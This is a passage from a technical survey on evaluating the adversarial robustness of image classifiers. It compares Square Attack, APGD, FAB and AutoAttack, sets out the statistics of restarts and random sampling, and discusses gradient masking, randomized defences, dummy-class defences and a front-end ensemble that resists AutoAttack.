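This gap in the proof corresponds to a weakness of the search. Suppose an image is misclassified when a checkerboard pattern covers it. Each pixel that moves towards the pattern lowers the margin by a small fixed amount, and each pixel that moves away raises it by the same amount. If the attack switches a uniform 4-by-4 block from one colour to its opposite, eight pixels move towards the pattern and eight move away, so the margin stays the same. In a 3-by-3 block, the split is five to four, so switching the whole block lowers the margin no more than changing one well-chosen pixel would. A gradient gives the right direction for every pixel at once, so the first step of APGD can produce the entire pattern.

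The search is even harder if the margin does not fall until the pattern is complete. Suppose the classifier makes an error only when a particular 6-by-6 patch contains a perfect checkerboard, and partial checkerboards do not affect the margin. Squares of 3 by 3 pixels or more can in principle produce this patch, because later squares can cover all but one corner pixel of an earlier square. But this takes many squares in the right order, and Square Attack discards each one unless it lowers the margin for some other reason.

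More queries would let the attack try more squares, but it would still discard the intermediate ones. Restarting does not provide a lucky starting point, because every run begins with vertical stripes, and the sign is constant down each column. APGD and FAB would also struggle with this example, because the margin does not respond to partial patterns and so they have no gradient to follow. When small improvements do exist, gradient attacks can combine many of them, while Square Attack needs each square to produce an improvement by itself.

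### Strong on ImageNet and MNIST, weaker on robust CIFAR-10 networks

Square Attack was the strongest score-based black-box attack of its time on ordinary ImageNet networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on three networks, with up to 10,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. It failed on 0.3% of images for one network and on none for the other two. It needed between 31 and 197 queries on average, and the best earlier attack needed 1.8 to 3 times as many. However, none of the networks had any defence, so nearly every image had adversarial examples that were easy to find.

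Square Attack also did well on MNIST networks trained to resist attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues had used 50 restarts on such networks, but in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, it was the best individual attack on all nine networks, counting one tie, with a single run of 5,000 queries. On one network, it reduced accuracy to 88.00%, compared with 93.56% for the best gradient attack.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack was not the best single attack on any of the 25 networks they tested with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Accuracy under Square Attack was always at least 6 points higher than under the full AutoAttack ensemble, and the median difference was about 10 points. In the worst case, accuracy was 71.43% under Square Attack and 0.26% under the ensemble. The most robust network in their comparison, by Carmon and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 66.63%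 under Square Attack and 59.53% under the ensemble, so Square Attack missed adversarial examples for 710 of the 10,000 test images.

These figures date from 2020, but later tests show the same pattern. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack was weaker than FAB and both versions of APGD on CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Other kinds of black-box attack also do badly against such networks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested LGV, which prepares its images on a substitute network and then submits them to the target. Its success rate on ImageNet fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had a defence from 2020.

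Square Attack remains competitive among black-box attacks. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), it was the most effective of eleven attacks on five of the eight models. Other shapes can work better than squares, though. *Superpixel Attack* changes regions that follow the content of the image, and its success rate was about 2 points higher on average than those of existing black-box attacks.

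The schedule explains only a small part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10. Yatsura and colleagues trained two small neural networks, one to choose the size of each square and one to choose its colour, based on the number of queries used so far and how often recent squares had lowered the margin. The size network kept the squares large for longer when many of them were lowering the margin. The colour network chose black and white more often than other colours. These are the two colours that shift all three channels in the same direction.

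On 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks, the learned version improved on the better of the two fixed schedules by an average of 4.3 points with 500 queries, but by only 0.4 points with 5,000, so better choices of squares mainly saved queries. On the network where AutoAttack's schedule left 53.6% accuracy and the original schedule left 50.8%, the learned version left 49.8%. The full AutoAttack ensemble had reduced that network's accuracy to 43.21%.

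The remaining gap is not surprising, because Square Attack gets from each query only whether a single square helped, while APGD gets a slope for every input value from a backward pass. On networks with informative gradients, Square Attack may find no adversarial examples that APGD missed. In *Less is more* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For three robust networks, adding Square Attack at the end roughly doubled the running time and fooled each network on at most one more image. For a fourth network, whose defence relied on making gradients uninformative, it raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

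## How much searching does the standard test do, and what can that rule out?

AutoAttack gives every image the same amount of search, whatever the network. Croce and Hein kept its cost close to what researchers were already spending on testing their own defences. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. For a single image it consists of 20 runs:

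| Attack | Runs | Length of each run | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 7,800 | 1,900 |

The pass counts are based on how many passes each attack needs per iteration, and they leave out a few evaluations at the start and end of a run. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the 20 runs finds an adversarial example, so only an image that withstands all of them uses the whole budget.

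The target classes are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so no run targets the other 990, although a run may still end in one of them by chance.

Croce and Hein changed the protocol for networks with a random component, which can give different answers to the same input. On these networks, APGD averages 20 gradients at every step. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average margin over 20 evaluations, and stops after 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class.

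### Larger budgets for the same attacks

Square Attack's original tests often allowed more queries than AutoAttack does. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 per image on ImageNet. On two MNIST networks trained to resist attacks, they ran it 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million, or 200 times AutoAttack's 5,000. The networks' accuracies under this attack were 88.25% and 92.58%, compared with 88.56% and 92.97% under AutoAttack's single run. The longer search therefore fooled the networks on only 31 and 39 more of the 10,000 test images, and some of that gain may come from a better schedule of square sizes.

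The network with sudden jumps in its scores gave a very different result. Croce and Hein attacked 500 images with ten runs of 10,000 queries each, 20 times the standard allowance, and accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%. The full AutoAttack ensemble had left accuracy at 18.50%.

On another CIFAR-10 network, a gradient attack did almost no better than AutoAttack, despite using about 19 times as many backward passes. The network's developers had tested it with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, and reported an accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84%.

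### What repeated failures rule out

Suppose that one run of an attack has a probability *q* of finding an adversarial example for a particular image. The probability comes from the attack's random choices, such as its starting point. If *n* runs are independent, the probability that all of them miss is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 10%, ten runs all miss about 35% of the time, and 50 runs all miss about 0.5% of the time.

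An evaluator has the opposite problem: all *n* runs have failed, and *q* is unknown. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. It is the solution of (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *q*, the logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred failures therefore put the limit at about 3%, and 10,000 put it at about 0.03%. The approximation is poor for small *n*. The exact limit is 26% after ten failures and 95% after one. AutoAttack runs Square Attack once, so after a failure, Square Attack might still succeed on 19 runs out of 20.

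Each of the nine targeted APGD runs aims at a different class, so they don't count as nine trials of the same kind. If "frog" is the only class that can overtake "cat" within the ball, the run aimed at "frog" may be the only one with a real chance of finding an adversarial example.

The 3/*n* limit also applies to each image separately. If 1,000 test images all had a *q* of exactly 3/*n*, *n* runs would fail on about 50 of them. The limit never reaches zero, however large *n* is. After 1,000 failures, *q* may still be 0.3%, and 1,000 restarts do miss some adversarial examples that researchers planted in networks.

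The formula requires independent trials with the same chance of success. Restarts of one attack from new random starting points meet this condition, as do points drawn uniformly from the ball. Queries within one run of Square Attack do not meet it, because each query's chance of success depends on the squares the attack has already kept.

A whole run counts as one trial, because a query's chance of success changes as the run proceeds. Early queries often fail even on images where the run later succeeds, since the margin usually has to be reduced in several steps. Later, the search may reach an image that no square of the current size can improve, so further queries at that size also fail. With no fixed probability of success per query, 5,000 failed queries can't support the upper limit of 0.06% that 5,000 independent trials would give.

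A steady score over several runs can also be misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times on 1,000 MNIST images with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, or one image. If each image has its own probability *q* of being fooled in a run, independently of the others, the variance of the number fooled is the sum of *q*(1 − *q*) over all images. A hundred images with a *q* of 1% would add only 0.99 to this sum, about the variance they observed. Each run would fool one of those hundred on average, so the score would look stable while the attack missed adversarial examples for almost a tenth of the test set.

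The runs with 50 restarts make this unlikely for that network. If those hundred images existed, 50 restarts would have found adversarial examples for about 39 of them and lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. In fact, they lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points more than a single run did. Images with a *q* of 0.01% could still be common, since 50 restarts would find adversarial examples for only one in 200 of them.

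### What restarts found

Restarts found far more on the same type of MNIST network when the perturbation limit was in the l2 norm. The network's training had used l-infinity perturbations, and its gradients are a poor guide for l2 attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues list the accuracy that remained after 1, 10 and 100 runs of PGD, and after one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries:

| l2 limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
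|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The network classifies about 98.5% of unaltered images correctly, so one run with a limit of 2.0 fooled it on roughly a fifth of those. If *q* were a fifth for every image, ten runs would leave an accuracy of about 12%, and 100 runs would leave practically nothing. The actual accuracies were 67.4% after ten runs and 59.8% after 100. So *q* must differ greatly between images, with PGD fooling some almost every time and others almost never. You therefore can't predict how many restarts the remaining images need from an average success rate over the test set.

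Square Attack's result shows that most of the images that survived 100 PGD runs were still vulnerable. With the limit at 2.0, at least 43% of all test images had an adversarial example that all 100 PGD runs missed.

Mosbach and colleagues used many more restarts on MNIST networks with an l-infinity limit of 0.3. Besides clean logit pairing, they tested logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training. Their default version of PGD took 40 small steps, and their stronger version took 200 steps, each about 20 times as large. The table adds the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues for Square Attack, with one run of up to 20,000 queries:

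| Training method | PGD, default, 1 run | PGD, stronger, 1 run | PGD, stronger, 10,000 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |

Restarts account for only part of the fall in accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1%. Better settings for a single run lowered accuracy by 33 points, and the other 9,999 runs lowered it by another 25. With logit squeezing, settings and restarts contributed about equally. An evaluator who added restarts but kept the default settings would have been repeating a weaker attack.

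The 10,000 runs of PGD took two million gradient steps for each image that survived. Square Attack used at most 20,000 forward passes, yet it reduced the accuracy of the network with logit squeezing further than PGD did. So for some images, PGD almost certainly missed adversarial examples in all 10,000 runs. The 3/*n* rule puts PGD's chance of success on those images below about 0.03% per run. That bound may well be correct, but it applies only to PGD with those settings, and Square Attack could fool the network on the same images in a single run.

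Square Attack does not always have this advantage. On a CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing and an l-infinity limit of 16/255, one run of Square Attack left 7.2% accuracy, one 400-step run of PGD left 7.0%, and 100 such PGD runs left 1.7%.

Restarts can also change which of two networks looks more robust. Mosbach and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training on MNIST with a version that added adversarial logit pairing, which encourages a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked copy. The version with logit pairing had higher accuracy under attack after one run of the stronger PGD (93.8% against 92.7%), but lower accuracy after 10,000 runs (85.7% against 88.0%). Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, warn more generally that accuracy under attack may not rank networks in the order of their true robustness, because it depends on the attack as well as the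 network.

### Why random sampling misses what one gradient step finds

The 3/*n* rule also applies to uniform samples from the perturbation ball, where *q* is the share of the ball that the network misclassifies. If 5,000 random points produce no error, *q* is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. Mu and Lim call this kind of statement probabilistic robustness and distinguish it from the claim that no adversarial example exists. Testing probabilistic robustness takes much less computation, since 299 samples without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of a ball is misclassified.

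A tiny share does not make an adversarial example hard to find, however. Take a CIFAR-10 image and suppose that the decision boundary is a flat plane at a fifth of the radius of an l2 ball around it. In 3,072 dimensions, the bound that Sutton and colleagues proved puts the share of the ball beyond the plane at no more than

½ × (1 − 0.2²)^1,536 ≈ 3 × 10^−28.

By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need at least 10^28 random points for a 95% chance of hitting the misclassified region. At a billion points per second, this would take more than 300 billion years.

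The gradient, by contrast, gives the shortest way across the plane, as Sutton and colleagues proved for a linear classifier with any steadily increasing loss. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and a step in that direction slightly longer than a fifth of the radius crosses the plane.

Their theorem concerns Euclidean distance, and they caution that l-infinity perturbations behave differently, because the Euclidean length of such a perturbation grows with the number of inputs. A similar calculation is possible for the l-infinity ball, but the answer depends on the direction of the boundary. Suppose that all 3,072 values matter equally, and that the image reaches the boundary when each value moves by 1.6/255 in the right direction. This is a fifth of the usual limit of 8/255. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, then limits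 the share of the ball beyond the boundary to

exp(−3,072 × 0.2² / 2) ≈ e^−61,

or about 2 × 10^−27. APGD's first step, which pushes nearly every value to its limit, would go well past the boundary. But if only one of the 3,072 values mattered, 40% of the ball would lie beyond the boundary, and a few random points would be enough to reveal it.

Real boundaries are not flat, but trained networks show a similar pattern. Sutton and colleagues extended their CIFAR-10 comparison to larger random perturbations and to other image collections. The last three columns give the share of the vulnerable images on which at least one of 2,000 random perturbations caused an error, with sizes relative to the adversarial change:

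| Test images | Input values | Fooled with a gradient | Random, up to 2 times as large | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
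| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The first three rows give medians over two-class networks, while the ImageNet networks distinguish 1,000 classes, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, random perturbations up to ten times as large as the adversarial one failed on more than 97% of the vulnerable ImageNet images.

An evaluator who had only the random perturbations could validly conclude that less than about 0.15% of the ball around each surviving image was misclassified, even though every one of these balls contained an adversarial example. Random noise finds errors more often when images lie extremely close to a boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed such a case, in which the chance of an error does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows, but such a classifier would be too sensitive to be of much practical use.

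### Estimating a very small share

Measuring a rare error rate takes even more samples than finding a single error. Plain sampling needs about 10 million evaluations to estimate a probability of 10^−5 to within 10%, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It needs about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at that rate.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* reduces the cost with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. For image classifiers, it estimates the share of the ball that the network misclassifies:

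1. The method draws 10,000 random points from the ball and ranks them by margin.
2. It keeps the tenth of the points with the lowest margins and copies them until there are 10,000 again.
3. It moves each copy through a random walk of, for example, 1,000 steps, and rejects any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the highest one it kept.
4. It repeats the ranking, copying and moving until the threshold reaches a margin of zero.

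Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so estimating a share of 10^−28 takes about 28 rounds. With these settings, that would take about 280 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need 10^28 or more. The method depends on the margin falling gradually towards an error, since otherwise the points it keeps are no closer to an error than the points it discards.

The paper tests the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already settled 500 questions about this network and showed that 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion points found none for eight of them. Splitting typically took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. But the network has only six inputs, so this result doesn't show that the method would find every adversarial example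 for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

Wang and colleagues replace the margin with a score for how close an input is, in a learned representation, to known errors. On MNIST, the average error of their estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller than the traditional method's. But the score requires labelled examples of errors, so it is better suited to measuring how common a known kind of error is than to finding a new kind.

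Splitting also needs a stopping rule, because it would otherwise run forever on an image with no adversarial examples. In its tests on an MNIST network, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* treats any misclassified share below e^−250, or about 3 × 10^−109, as zero. The paper acknowledges that adversarial examples may occupy a smaller share than this, or have no volume at all, and recommends the method for errors that arise by chance rather than through an adversary. In the earlier example, where a flat boundary lies at half the radius of an l2 ball, the misclassified share is far below the cut-off, so the method would report zero even though a single gradient step leads to an adversarial example.

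## Why do gradients and scores lead the search away from an adversarial example?

A gradient attack can find adversarial examples that fill only a tiny share of the ball if the margin falls on the way to them. If the margin rises instead, both the gradient attack and a search that only compares scores move away from them.

Suppose that a perturbation is a single number *d* between −1 and 1, and that the margin is 0.6 + 0.4*d* except in a notch between *d* = 0.899 and *d* = 0.901, where it is −0.01. Outside the notch, the margin rises from 0.2 at *d* = −1 to 1 at *d* = 1, so the classifier is right. Every *d* in the notch is an adversarial example.

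Outside the notch, the slope is 0.4 everywhere, so gradient descent on the margin lowers *d* at each step and ends at −1. APGD gets there in one step because its first step is as wide as the ball. FAB extends the line to where the margin would reach zero, at *d* = −1.5. That is outside the permitted range, so the evaluator counts the image as robust. The attacks calculate correctly, since the slope is exact and the margin outside the notch is lowest at *d* = −1.

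Greedy random search, which keeps a random change only if it lowers the margin, also drifts towards −1. From there, only a jump of about 1.9 into the notch would lower the margin further. If the search draws each new *d* from the whole range, each draw has a 0.002/2, or 0.1%, chance of hitting the notch, and 5,000 draws have a 99.3% chance of hitting it at least once. A search that makes only short moves never reaches the notch. Square Attack would also fail, because it tries only −1 and 1.

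With more dimensions, the notch can be far harder to hit. Suppose the margin depends in the same way on the average of *n* numbers, and a point is in the notch only if all *n* lie between 0.899 and 0.901. A random point then has a 0.001^*n* chance of being in the notch. This is one in a million for two numbers, 10^−30 for ten, and 10^−9,216 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. But if only one particular value had to lie in that interval, the chance would still be 0.1%, however many other values the image had.

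Restarts help little, because a run that starts outside the notch usually moves away from it. In one dimension, about 5% of runs start to the right of the notch and would fall into it if their steps were at most 0.002. Longer steps usually jump over it. Most networks compute continuous functions, so a real notch would have steep sides instead of a sudden drop. These sides slope into the notch, but an attack has to land on one of them first.

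### Useless slopes, informative scores

Gradient masking is a different problem, in which the scores may improve steadily on the way to an adversarial example but the gradient does not indicate the direction to follow.

Suppose the margin is 0.3 + 0.4*d* + 0.001 sin(10,000*d*), where *d* ranges from −1 to 1. The margin is negative when *d* is below about −0.75, so an eighth of the range is adversarial. The sine term adds ripples that change the margin by at most 0.001, but their slope is up to 25 times as steep as the linear term's slope of 0.4, so the gradient has the wrong sign at 49% of points. If the margin is the average of 3,072 such expressions, one for each value in the image, a gradient step moves almost half of the values the wrong way, and the effects nearly cancel. Square Attack compares scores at points much further apart than the ripples, so it can still lower the margin.

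Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence rounds the pixel values or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one computation to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

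They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on such gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. To get past a component with no useful gradient, they ran the network normally in the forward pass but replaced the component with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the component changes the image only slightly, the backward pass can treat it as leaving the image unchanged. This method, called BPDA, cut the accuracy of PixelDefend to 9%. Uesato and colleagues instead attacked PixelDefend by estimating slopes from scores, which needs no gradients from the network.

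Even without any special component, cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network is overconfident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two types of ballot-reading network, which often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. A modified version of the DLR loss solved the problem.

Shattered gradients are still common in purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers that compress and then reconstruct the image. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that computed gradients through the purifier but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. Another kept much of its accuracy under all of these attacks. The attacks that used its true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, so gradient masking was not the main reason for its robustness.

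Diffusion purifiers add random noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps with a neural network. Storing all the intermediate results for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so many evaluators have used approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that one CIFAR-10 purifier's accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with approximate gradients and 35.96% with full gradients, at the same step size.

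Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found problems in all earlier code that aimed to compute them. In some code, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other code ignored one of the ways the original image influences the purified one. With corrected gradients, AutoAttack did significantly better than the attacks in earlier evaluations, which had overstated the purifiers' robustness.

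### Masking by accident

Gradient masking can also arise in ordinary training. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its attacked copy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 ten times with identical settings and different random seeds. In seven of the ten runs, accuracy was at least 8 points higher under a 10-step PGD attack than under Square Attack, which they took as a sign of masking. The table compares a regular run with an unstable one:

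| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Anyone who used PGD to choose between the two networks would have picked the unstable one, even though it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The unstable network's loss surface was much more rugged, with many local peaks where a gradient attack can get stuck. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the gradient attack used in training. At some points during training, it classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones.

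The training settings strongly affected how often runs were unstable. None of ten runs was unstable with batches of 512 images instead of 256, while all ten were unstable with the penalty reduced to a third. AutoAttack revealed the problem here only because it includes Square Attack. Under each of the three gradient attacks, accuracy was still about 19%.

### Each attack fails on a different network

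On other networks, Square Attack is the attack that fails. The four attacks gave very different results on three CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation. The perturbation limit was 0.031 for the network by Xiao and colleagues and 8/255 for the other two.

| Developers of the network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
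| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Among the 49 non-random networks in the evaluation, each attack had its worst failure on one of these three. We measured failure by how far an attack fell behind the best single attack on the same network. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, falling behind by at most 12 points. FAB fell behind by as much as 59 points, Square Attack by as much as 71, and APGD with cross-entropy by as much as 89.

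On the first network, APGD with cross-entropy failed on almost every image, but targeted APGD succeeded on all of them. The network therefore had useful gradients, but cross-entropy was the wrong loss for finding them. On the second, the network with sudden jumps in its scores, the jumps made FAB's estimates of the distance to the boundary useless. APGD did better than FAB, and Square Attack did best. On the third, both versions of APGD found adversarial examples for nearly every image, while FAB and Square Attack missed most of them.

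Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail in different ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried three older black-box attacks on the MNIST network trained against l-infinity perturbations. With an l2 limit of 2.5, the network's accuracy was 32.4% under Bandits, 75.8% under SimBA and 94.9% under SignHunter. It was 2.4% under Square Attack and 36.0% under 100 runs of PGD.

SignHunter did so badly because it changes every pixel by the same amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with an l2 limit of 2.5 each pixel can change by only 2.5/√784, or about 0.09. The network's training had covered l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, so SignHunter searched only a region where the network was robust. Square Attack's l2 version can make larger changes in a few places.

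### Randomness in the network

Some defences add random noise to the image or choose at random between several networks, so a single gradient reflects only one random version of the network. To correct for this, attackers usually average the gradients over many versions, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Randomness in the classifier also makes the scores unreliable. Square Attack compares each new margin with the lowest one it has recorded so far. Suppose the true margin is 2.0 and noise shifts each reading by up to 0.5. After many queries, the attack has probably recorded a margin close to 1.5 by luck. If a later square lowers the true margin to 1.9, its reading will be between 1.4 and 2.4, so the attack will usually reject the square. Averaging repeated readings reduces the problem but uses more queries.

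Randomness alone did not stop gradient attacks on one randomized CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests. APGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy to 48.81%, below the 51.48% its developers had reported. Square Attack did much worse, leaving accuracy at 78.61% even though it averaged 20 outputs per step.

It can do so in combination with other features. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. An operation called CrossMax first rescales the predictions, then takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, strengthened their attack on it in stages, using 100 test images from each collection and a limit of 8/255:

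| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| ... on a copy of the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| ... with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ... with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

From the third stage on, the attack searched for adversarial examples on a copy of the network that took a simple average of the predictions, then tried them on the real network. This produced the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The full defence had a spiky loss surface. Holding the random choices fixed made it much smoother, but a local minimum remained that could still trap an attack. Although the defence was not robust, attacks on it produced perturbations that looked like the target class, which is typical of robust networks and often used to argue that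 a network is robust.

AutoAttack's code accounts for some of the high scores of random defences. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found that PGD with averaged gradients was generally stronger than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a similar gap and attributes it to a flaw in how AutoAttack's version for random networks selects the final image. Correcting the flaw lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 10 points and made the two attacks' results similar.

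The result also depends on how many times the evaluator runs the random network on the final image. Most evaluations of diffusion purifiers purified the image only once. Kassis and colleagues purified it several times and counted the attack as successful if any run led to an error. This criterion and their corrected gradients together brought robustness below 17.19%. Part of the drop therefore comes from a stricter test of the defense, which is appropriate when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

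### Scores that lead to the wrong place

Some defences change the outputs so that a lower margin no longer means the image is closer to an error. A dummy-class defence gives the network two outputs for each class, such as "cat" and "dummy cat", and counts both as "cat". During training, the network learns to classify attacked images of cats as "dummy cat".

Suppose the logits are 6.1 for "cat", 4.5 for "dummy cat" and 4.0 for "dog". The ordinary margin is "cat" minus the highest other logit, or 1.6. The easiest way to lower it is to raise "dummy cat". If an attack raises this logit to 7.0, the ordinary margin falls to −0.9 and the attack appears to have succeeded, but the final answer is still "cat". That answer depends on the higher of the two cat logits minus the highest logit of any other class, and this margin has risen from 2.1 to 3.0. Gradient attacks and Square Attack both have this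 problem because they minimise the wrong quantity.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers both cat logits together. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack, 32.01% after 100 iterations of the new attack, and 29.52% after 1,000 iterations of a version that also targets particular classes. AutoAttack also overestimated accuracy by 10 to 26 points on the other five networks tested. The gradients were good enough to find these adversarial examples in 100 steps once the attack's objective was to lower both logits.

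A defence can also alter the scores it returns to a black-box attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that consistently steers the search in the wrong direction. An attacker can average out random noise by repeating queries, but not an error that is the same every time. In the paper's tests, the defence was more robust than two earlier ones even when the attacker adapted to it. The defence doesn't protect against white-box attackers, who can read the weights and compute the unaltered scores.

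### A front end that defeats gradient attacks, and an ensemble that defeats Square Attack

AutoAttack relies on at least one of its attacks working when the others fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a simple way to make them all fail at once.

They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an existing classifier and trained the combination on adversarial examples, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. They used an extremely low learning rate, around 10^−6, and at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens. The trained front end changed images very little, and the combined network kept the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

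They also built random ensembles of three such networks, which choose one of the three at random for every prediction and every gradient. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255, for a classifier of the vision transformer type:

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no front end | 97% | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
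| Single, with front end | 97% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble, no front ends | 97% | 1% | 78% | not applicable |
| Random ensemble, with front ends | 96% | 96% | 81% | 1% |

The front end stopped PGD but not Square Attack, and the random ensemble did the reverse. A network that combined them resisted both attacks. APGD and FAB did somewhat better than PGD on the single network with a front end, but they still left an accuracy of 85%.

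Against the ensemble with front ends, APGD with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack left 74% accuracy. The best networks on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, scored 71.1% at the time with extra training data and 66.6% without. On CIFAR-100, similar ensembles reached 54%, compared with 42.7% for the best ranked network. On ImageNet, they reached 63%, compared with 59.6%. The ensembles were tested on small samples, so their figures are uncertain by 5 to 9 points. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized networks, but developers can still run AutoAttack on one and publish the score.

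The attack in the last column is a form of BPDA. Because the front end barely changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues computed the gradient of the classifier alone and used it to attack the whole network. Ten steps with five restarts reduced accuracy to almost zero.

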